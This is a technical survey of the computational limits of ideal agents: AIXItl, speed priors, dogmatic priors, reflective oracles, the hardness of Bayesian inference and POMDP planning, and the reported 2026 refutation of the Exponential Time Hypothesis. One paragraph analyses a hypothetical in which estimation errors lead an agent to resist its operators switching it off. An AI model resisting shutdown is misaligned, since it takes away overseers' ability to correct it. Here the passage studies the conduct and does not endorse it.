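Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, is guaranteed to be as fast as any program, up to a constant factor, on problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each ℓ-bit program about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. If some ℓ-bit program finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search needs about 2^ℓ·t steps. The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10³⁰.

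An agent cannot check a plan for earning future reward in this way before acting. Hutter's computable agent, AIXItl, relies on proofs instead. Each candidate program has to output an action together with an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before acting, it goes through all strings of a chosen length P and finds those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own expected reward.
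2. It keeps the programs with such a proof that are no longer than l bits.
3. At every decision, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl's estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within these limits. Each decision takes about t·2^l steps. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and a single step (l = 100, t = 1), each decision would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Checking the proofs at the start takes roughly another P²·2^P steps. Even if P were only 200, this would take about 10³⁹ years on the same machine.

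Hutter wrote in his first report on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, that the best conceivable result would be an agent that needs only time t to match every program limited to time t. He thought the most he could realistically hope for was a constant multiple of t, and the constant turned out to be 2^l. The guarantee also excludes programs that act well but cannot justify their actions with a provable estimate. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

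Speed priors change the prior instead, by giving less weight to slow programs. In one version, a program that needs t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the probability of x. By the same argument as for M, the predictor makes at most ℓ + log₂ t errors on the output of an ℓ-bit program. For a 100-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, the bound is about 140 errors. The bound now grows as the sequence gets longer, but only slowly if the program is fast. But the prior is computable, because all the programs still running after T steps can add at most 1/T to the probability of x, so a computer can run programs until its estimate is as accurate as required.

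This prior is computable, but computing it can be infeasible because a long string can have a tiny probability, and T must then be enormous. Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that the prior predicts well if a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities. They also proved that computing it takes more than polynomial time and at most doubly exponential time. Monte Carlo AIXI and trained universal predictors are more practical, but have weaker guarantees.

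### Bad priors

Unlimited computing power would not make AIXI reliable. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, but for prediction this choice changes the error bound only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that the effect of this choice on AIXI is not similarly limited.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives no reward from then on. The prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. Departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), since only ξ offers any reward for it.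 AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so.

For instance, suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep following a policy that earned only 0.02.

Pareto optimality does not exclude such agents, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment leads both to the first point where they act differently, then rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing, so the rival cannot do at least as well in every environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score on an intelligence measure that averages reward over all environments, but only if the measure uses the same universal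 machine as the agent. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these universal machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the new machine run the ordinary machine's programs with only a short translator would not rule them out, since 7 bits are enough for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. The result does not extend to an AIXI that cares only about the next reward, which succeeds at prediction because no threat about the future can deter it. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in MDPs where they can always return to every state, if they look further and further ahead.

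AIXI explores too little to correct its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate this. A Thompson-sampling agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Exploration can be dangerous where mistakes are permanent. For alignment, this means that showing a system to be close to AIXI would not show that it acts well without an argument about its prior.

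### Agents that model their equals

Bayesian convergence proofs assume that the agent's prior gives some probability to the true environment. AIXI's prior covers only environments that programs can simulate, and no program can compute AIXI, so the prior leaves out any environment that contains another AIXI. Extending the prior makes the agent harder to compute, and the new prior still leaves out environments that contain another agent of the same kind.

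Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. If the players' beliefs cover only a certain class of strategies, that class must therefore also contain best responses to those beliefs. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the grain-of-truth problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. If we add tit for tat to the class, then for some probabilities none of the strategies in it is a best response.

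Players cannot solve the problem by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another without end. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability above p?", where T may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases it may answer at random. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs each bit with probability ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

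An agent with such an oracle can choose between two actions by asking it whether the first is worth more. Leike and colleagues prove that the class of policies computable with the oracle includes all computable policies and the Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole class. An agent can therefore assign some probability to opponents as powerful as itself. Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply because they assume that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, but some strategies that use the oracle have none.

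Leike and colleagues also show that one such oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure assigns provisional answers to the first k questions, runs the programs concerned for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it cannot extend the answers to the next question, it revises earlier ones. Each answer changes only a finite number of times, but the procedure gives no signal when an answer has become final.

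Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and supply a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting that the earlier paper lacked. What follows about equilibrium depends on what the players know:

- If they know the game and each other's strategies, there is an exact Nash equilibrium in limit-computable strategies.
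- If they know the game, which repeats for ever, but not the strategies, Bayesian players eventually play almost as in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than ε by switching.
- If they do not know the game either, Bayesian players can fail. Players who use Thompson sampling succeed, in the sense that the probability of each being within ε of a best response approaches 1.

Leike and colleagues illustrate the failure with matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. With dogmatic priors, the first player can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and never tries tails, which would win two thirds.

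The convergence theorems show that a suitable round exists, or that a probability approaches 1, but not how long this takes. Each move also depends on a limit-computable oracle, so however long a real computer worked on a move, its answer might still change. The players must also share the same oracle, although many exist. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify in general. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

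## Hardness proofs for inference and planning

An agent with a finite, correct model of its environment has a much easier task than AIXI, which has to consider every program that might describe its environment. A program can compute the exact probability of any event in the model, and the best plan for any fixed number of steps, by going through every case. But the number of cases can grow exponentially. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved for many kinds of model that no method is likely to avoid this growth in the worst case.

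### Inference in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network stores the probabilities of many variables compactly. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that influence it directly. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete set of values:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ Pr(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A Bayesian network with fifty yes-or-no variables covers 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, but if each variable has at most three parents, the network's probability tables have at most 400 rows in total. Inference means calculating how probable the values of some variables are given the observed values of others, as a Bayesian agent does when it updates its beliefs.

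Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the reason is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Take this 3-SAT formula:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d) and (a or not c or not d)

We can turn it into a network query in four steps:

1. For each of the letters a, b, c and d, create a variable with no parents that is true with probability ½.
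2. For each condition in brackets, create a variable whose parents are the three letters in the condition. Its table gives a probability of 1 in the seven rows where the condition holds, and 0 in the row where it fails.
3. Create a variable E₁ that is true exactly when the first two conditions hold, and a variable E₂ that is true exactly when E₁ is true and the third condition holds.
4. Ask for the probability that E₂ is true.

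All 16 assignments of truth values to the letters are equally likely. Each condition fails for two of them, and no assignment fails two conditions, so 10 assignments satisfy the formula and the probability is 10/16, or 0.625. If no assignment satisfied the formula, the probability would be exactly 0, so any fast method for exact inference would also decide 3-SAT quickly. Joining the conditions one at a time keeps the network small. A formula with 100 letters and 400 conditions needs about 4,900 table rows, whereas a single variable with all 400 conditions as parents would need 2⁴⁰⁰ rows.

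The query's answer also gives the number of solutions (0.625 × 16 = 10), so exact inference is at least as hard as counting them. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P, which complexity theorists believe is much harder than NP. Dan Roth developed this connection in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996) and proved that counting is intractable even for some formulas that are easy to satisfy. For example, if a formula contains no negations, making every letter true satisfies it, but counting its solutions is still hard.

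### Approximate beliefs

An agent rarely needs exact probabilities, and some approximations are easy. We can simulate the network above by flipping a coin for each letter and checking whether E₂ comes out true. About 26,500 simulations give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability 99% of the time, however large the network. This doesn't decide 3-SAT, because a formula with 100 letters and one solution comes out true with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to distinguish from 0 with this many simulations.

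But an agent needs probabilities given its evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4. We could use it to estimate the probability that a is true given that E₂ is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.1, so some solution makes a true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 0.9, so some solution makes a false. We could give a that value, add it to the evidence, and do the same for b, c and d. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one, so if the resulting values don't satisfy the formula, it has no solution. Fast randomised algorithms can't approximate these probabilities either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm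 that never wrongly answers yes.

Simulation fails here because it has to discard every run that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the first usable run takes about 10³⁰ attempts on average.

The same difficulty arises when an agent wants only the best explanation of what it has observed, such as the most likely combination of faults in a plant. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij cite proofs that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum. Even finding an explanation with a probability of at least q is NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1. They were replying to cognitive scientists who accepted that Bayesian models of the mind are intractable but assumed that people could approximate them. Kwisthout and his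 colleagues argue that approximation algorithms, which often run quickly and perform well, do so only on some inputs, and that modellers have to identify those inputs before they can call a model tractable. They don't deny that minds approximate.

Weakening the problem in other ways may not help. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) proves that several relaxed forms of counting, which practitioners use in the hope of combining speed with rigorous error bounds, offer no real complexity-theoretic advantage.

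### Planning

An agent with correct beliefs must still work out what to do. The complexity of planning depends on what the agent can observe, how many agents are acting, and how far ahead they must plan.

| Planning problem | Complexity | Year of proof | Is a polynomial-time method possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, with every state listed | P-complete | 1987 | Yes |
| STRIPS: does any plan reach the goal? | PSPACE-complete | 1994 | Only if P = PSPACE |
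| POMDP, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | 1987 | Only if P = PSPACE |
| MDP, with a compressed description | EXP-hard, even to approximate | 2001 | No |
| Two agents with separate observations, fixed number of steps | NEXP-complete | 2000 | No |
| POMDP, unlimited number of steps, no discounting | Undecidable | 1999 | No algorithm of any speed |

STRIPS is a planning language from 1971 that does not model chance. It describes the world by a list of true-or-false conditions, and the agent knows which of them hold at the start. Each operator, or type of action, has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions that it makes true or false. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every operator has only two preconditions and two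 postconditions.

Planning is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. If the operators make a row of 30 switches count in binary, getting from all off to all on takes over a billion steps. A program can still search for such a plan with little memory. To test for a plan of N steps, it tries every possible halfway state and tests each half in the same way, so it stores only about log₂ N states at once. To prove hardness, Bylander shows that operators can simulate any Turing machine that uses polynomial memory, with one operator for each of the machine's rules at each tape position.

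Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis analysed MDPs and POMDPs in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). In an MDP, the agent sees the full state and can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, although the problem is P-complete, which suggests that parallel processors would not speed it up much. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state, as in a POMDP.

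Partial observation enlarges the search for a policy. Suppose there are two actions and two possible observations, and the agent acts h times. It has observed nothing before its first action, has one of two possible histories before its second, one of four before its third, and so on. A deterministic policy picks an action for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(h−1) = 2^h − 1 histories, so there are 2^(2^h − 1) policies. That is 8 policies for two steps, 128 for three, 2³¹ (about 2 billion) for five, and 2¹⁰²³ (about 9 × 10³⁰⁷) for ten.

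Planning can be feasible even when the number of possible policies is enormous. An MDP with 1,000 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that depend only on the state, but standard methods find the best one without listing them all. They can choose an action for each state separately because the past does not matter once the agent knows the state. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on the whole history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that some optimal policies probably have no short description of any kind, so an agent might lack the memory to store its best policy even if someone else had found it.

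The polynomial time for MDPs is also of limited help, because it is polynomial in the number of states. The plant with 50 pumps has 2⁵⁰ states, but a designer would describe it by stating how each pump wears. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), prove that even approximately optimal planning is EXP-hard for such compressed descriptions. Since P ≠ EXP is proven, no polynomial-time planner can find approximately optimal plans for all of them, even when the agent observes the full state.

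### No time limit, and more than one agent

If the agent can go on acting indefinitely, the planning problem may not be computable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) is the journal version. The proof adapts a known result about probabilistic automata, machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No program can decide in general whether some string brings such a machine to an accepting state with more than a given probability. If the symbols stand for actions, the string is a plan for an agent that observes nothing.

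This holds even though the POMDP is finite and the agent knows it exactly, so the uncomputability, unlike much of AIXI's, does not come from learning. Without discounting, the result also rules out approximation. Discounting makes approximation computable because it makes distant rewards negligible. If each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total. But with two possible observations per step, looking 66 steps ahead involves about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible observation histories.

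Agents that work together but cannot share what they see face a harder problem than a single agent does. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), consider a team with a common reward, such as two robots pushing a box. They prove that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, even if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The proof is a reduction from a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles of certain types can cover an n-by-n board under rules about which types may be neighbours. In the equivalent planning problem:

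1. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its square, without knowing the other agent's square.
3. The agents lose 1 if the two answers break a neighbour rule, or if they name different tiles for the same square. Otherwise they lose nothing. (One further rule fixes the tile in the first corner.)

The agents are guaranteed to lose nothing only if both answer from the same valid tiling. Revealing the squares takes 4 log₂ n steps, so a 40-step problem can encode a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares. A perfect policy must then contain a tiling of about a million squares. The environment's state stays small because it records only how the two squares are related, for example whether they are neighbours.

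In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues extended the proof to two agents whose combined observations reveal the full state. If these agents could pool their observations at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP. Because P ≠ NEXP is proven, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the decentralised problem in general. Any exact method probably takes doubly exponential time.

### Nearly optimal plans

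Lusena and colleagues ask whether a planner could at least guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. Their proof for agents that observe nothing starts from a 3-SAT formula with m conditions. The environment picks one condition at random, the agent chooses true or false for each variable in turn, and it succeeds if its choices satisfy the picked condition. Since the agent sees nothing, its policy is a fixed assignment of truth values. If the formula has a solution, the best policy always succeeds. If it has none, every assignment fails at least one condition, so the chance of success is at most 1 − 1/m.

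With ten conditions, the agent's chance of success is 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.9 if it doesn't, and a rough approximation might not distinguish the two. The proof therefore makes the agent repeat the task m² times, which is 100 here, and rewards it only if it succeeds every time. If the formula has no solution, the chance of this is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A fast planner that guaranteed even 1% of the best value would reveal whether the formula has a solution, so no such planner can exist unless P = NP.

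Similar limits apply to other kinds of policy. If the agent's action may depend only on its current observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy at least as good as the average one unless P = NP. If the action may depend on the whole history, even estimating the best achievable value to within a constant factor in polynomial time is impossible unless P = PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues advise developers not to seek algorithms that guarantee both speed and quality for POMDPs in general, but add that existing algorithms will still be both fast and close to optimal on many instances.

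### Restrictions that help

Guarantees become possible again if the environment has a suitable structure. For Bayesian networks, the most important measure of structure is treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables an algorithm must handle together when it breaks the network into a tree of overlapping groups. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and a 50 by 50 square grid of variables has a treewidth of 50. Exact inference takes roughly n·d^(w+1) steps for n variables with d values each and treewidth w. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables, this is 64,000 steps if the treewidth is 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ if it is 50.

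*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces this method to work by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter in 1988. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can be efficient unless treewidth is small. In a real environment, small treewidth means that influences are mostly local. A row of pumps along one pipe may have small treewidth if each pump affects only the next, but a dense mesh of pipes may not.

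Kwisthout (2015) shows that when an agent wants only the best explanation, some forms of approximation can be efficient even in networks with a large treewidth, if that explanation is highly probable. A plant can meet this condition when one fault clearly accounts for the alarms, but not when thousands of combinations of faults are equally plausible.

Noise can also make inference easier. Huggins describes an algorithm, published by Dagum and Luby in 1997, that approximates probabilities in polynomial time as long as no table entry is extreme. For each value of a variable, the ratio between the highest and lowest probability in the table must not be too large. The pump alarm meets this condition because it sounds with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, a ratio of 4. The network for the 3-SAT formula violates it because its tables contain zeros. So does the network for any plant with strict rules,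 such as an interlock that always stops a pump when a valve is shut.

Bylander shows that STRIPS planning drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if operators can make conditions true but never false, because no useful plan then needs more steps than there are conditions. Bylander also identifies several tractable kinds of STRIPS problem. For example, planning takes polynomial time if each operator changes only one condition and requires only that certain conditions be true. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, meets these restrictions. An agent can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. But finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, so it may be tractable to guarantee that an agent reaches its goal even when it is intractable to guarantee that it does so in the fewest steps.

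For POMDPs, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, restrict the agent's sensors and leave the dynamics of the environment completely free. Their condition, γ-observability, is that for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ·‖b − b′‖₁

Here Oᵀb gives the probability of each observation under belief b, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Two beliefs that differ substantially must lead the agent to expect substantially different observations. For a single pump whose alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.2 if it is not, γ is 0.6.

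Under this condition, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose one agent starts with the right belief and another starts with no idea of the state, and both update on the same observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ·S, where S is the number of states. A planner can therefore ignore all but the most recent observations and actions. It finds a policy within ε of optimal in time

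H·(O·A)^(C·log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where H is the number of steps, O and A are the numbers of observations and actions, and C is a constant. This is quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

The bound can still be large in practice. For the single pump, the expected difference takes 39 steps to fall below 0.01, and with two observations and two actions there are 4³⁹, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of that length. Simpler methods solve a problem with one pump, because a belief about it is a single number. They become too slow when there are many hidden states, and the new algorithm should help in those cases.

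A designer can often meet the condition by installing better sensors, which is easier than changing how the environment behaves. But γ can be tiny even when the sensors clearly distinguish any two states. Suppose each of 50 pumps has its own alarm, so any two states of the plant produce clearly different patterns of alarms. One belief is that an even number of pumps are worn, with all such states equally likely, and another is the same but for an odd number. These beliefs have no state in common, yet they predict almost identical patterns of alarms. Here γ is at most 0.6⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹, which makes the time bound useless. Golowich and colleagues also show, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that requiring only pairs of individual states to look different is not enough for fast planning.

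### Agents that act optimally given their beliefs

Proofs about ideal agents often assume that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs. No feasible agent can satisfy this assumption in every environment in one of these hard classes. For some classes this is proven, and for others it holds unless an unlikely equality such as P = PSPACE is true. Even if the agent's model of the world is correct, it may be unable to work out what the model implies about its evidence, or which plan is best.

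Suppose a theorem states that an agent will let its operators switch it off, because this has the highest expected utility whenever the agent is unsure what they want. For a feasible agent, the proof also needs a premise about how accurately the agent estimates those utilities. If being switched off is worth 10 and resisting is worth 9, the agent will always choose correctly if each estimate is wrong by at most 0.4, but not if the errors can reach 0.6. Calling the agent "approximately Bayesian" does not bound these errors. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) examines three possible meanings of the claim that the human mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with all of them.

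The worst instances may be rare, and some evidence supports this. Golowich and colleagues point out that one of the original hardness proofs for POMDPs uses environments where the agent learns nothing about the hidden state, and few designers would build a controller without sensors. Solvers also do well on many practical problems. However, the networks that make inference hard contain strict logical rules, which are common in engineered systems.

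This reply becomes a guarantee only if we know which instances the agent will meet and can prove that its algorithm succeeds on nearly all of them. The tolerable failure rate depends on how often the agent decides and how much harm a failure does. If the algorithm fails on one instance in a million, an agent that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The agent's own actions can also change the distribution of instances. For example, a controller that keeps linking pumps to share their load may gradually raise a plant's treewidth from small to large.

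Sometimes the agent can detect the difficulty in advance. For any fixed limit on treewidth, a program can check in polynomial time whether a network is within the limit. A controller could run this check first, calculate exact probabilities if the network passes, and otherwise shut the pumps down and call an engineer. Its designers would then have to prove that the shutdown is safe, but they would no longer need to assume that hard instances are rare.

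## Unproved assumptions behind hardness results, and the one refuted in 2026

Many hardness proofs for inference and planning depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. The weakest is P ≠ NP, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT but not one that takes n^(log n) steps, and does not cover randomised algorithms. Researchers who want sharper lower bounds therefore adopt stronger assumptions, which are also more likely to be false. In October 2026, one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false.

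### The assumptions and how they are related

In the table, n is the number of variables in a formula. The problem k-SAT is like 3-SAT, but each condition can contain up to k statements.

| Assumption | Content | Main use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT | Ruling out fast exact algorithms | Open |
| NP ≠ RP | No randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, even if it may miss a solution half the time | The same, for agents that randomise | Open |
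| PPAD is hard | No polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD, a class that includes finding Nash equilibria | Limits on computing equilibria | Open |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Certain problems are hard on randomly drawn instances | Encryption, and limits on learning | Open; each needs its own check |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | For every ε > 0, 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps | Replacing ETH | Open |
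| ETH | For some c > 0, 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^(cn) steps | Estimating how long hard problems take | False |
| Randomised ETH | The same, for randomised algorithms | Limits on learning agents | False |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^((1−ε)n) steps | Exact exponents, even for problems in P | False |

SETH implies ETH, ETH implies SH, and SH implies P ≠ NP. Randomised ETH implies both ETH and NP ≠ RP, and NP ≠ RP implies P ≠ NP. Secure encryption also requires NP ≠ RP, because a fast randomised algorithm for problems in NP could find the key. The hardness of PPAD implies P ≠ NP, and researchers have derived it from cryptographic assumptions. In 2022, for instance, Bitansky and colleagues derived it from the assumed hardness of repeated squaring and of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations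 that contain small random errors. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites this result and several others like it.

The evidence for these assumptions also differs. William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, points out that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He finds this a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failure to find such an algorithm. He knew of no comparable argument for ETH, or for two conjectures that Anthropic refuted at about the same time, one on finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other on finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points.

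### The refutation of ETH

OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October 2026. For any fixed k, its algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m conditions has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O in the second exponent stands for an unspecified constant factor. Because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which contradicts ETH.

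Anthropic published its own proof within a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added in November and call elementary and self-contained.

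The new algorithms that refute ETH are deterministic and count solutions, so they also refute a whole series of related hypotheses. Chen, Rothblum and colleagues (2019) listed the series in a talk on *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*. Each hypothesis is an exponential version of a classical conjecture. ETH corresponds to P ≠ NP, and the others allow randomness, nondeterminism or counting.

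Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. Take three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, we could count the solutions for each rule separately and multiply, but both depend on switch 2. The algorithm gets around this as follows:

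1. It gives each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores and adding up over all settings gives the number of solutions.
2. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 by a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. The total now depends on T, and here it equals 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits. The first rule has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
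4. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to T = 0, where the total is 5.

In a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs many values and slopes. The problem also never splits completely, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of a few summary numbers, such as how many switches are on in each group. The hard part of the proof is choosing the blends so that the total work stays well below 2ⁿ steps.

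### The size at which the new bound helps

Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. For n = 1,000, the exponent is about 1,051, so the bound is worse than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needed to try every assignment. The bound equals that of trying every assignment at n = 65,536. For n = 2⁶⁴, the exponent is 0.75n, which is still more than 10¹⁹.

The actual constant is much larger. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 2, the bound would beat exhaustive search only beyond about 10³² variables. The threshold would be about 10¹²⁶ with a constant of 3 and about 10³⁵¹⁷ with a constant of 10. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof and find that, if the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, the proof guarantees an improvement only when n + m has more than a billion binary digits.

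According to Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions in total. The refutation removes the premise of many lower bounds, but it doesn't give any agent a faster way to plan, because no computer could store a formula that large.

Fortnow adds that the consequences of ETH may still be true, because a false premise does not make a conclusion false. The algorithm also gives no speedup for many problems in NP, even in theory. The best known methods for Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps, because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A subexponential algorithm for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

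Translating a problem into a formula can cancel the gain if it increases the number of variables by even a factor of log n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that Vertex Cover and Independent Set now have subexponential algorithms, but that related problems whose solution must form a connected network do not clearly benefit. The natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new bound about n·√log n·log log n, more than n.

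The refutation of ETH leaves P versus NP open, although Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it. Anthropic later proved VP ≠ VNP by showing that computing the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix, takes circuits of more than polynomial size. This does not settle P versus NP either, because these circuits only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also read the individual bits of a number and use them to determine its next step.

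### Learning with linear values

Some proofs about agents need only the weaker assumptions. One of the most important concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trying actions. If there are too many states to learn a value for each, the agent can describe a state s by d numbers, called features, and estimate its value as a weighted sum:

V(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

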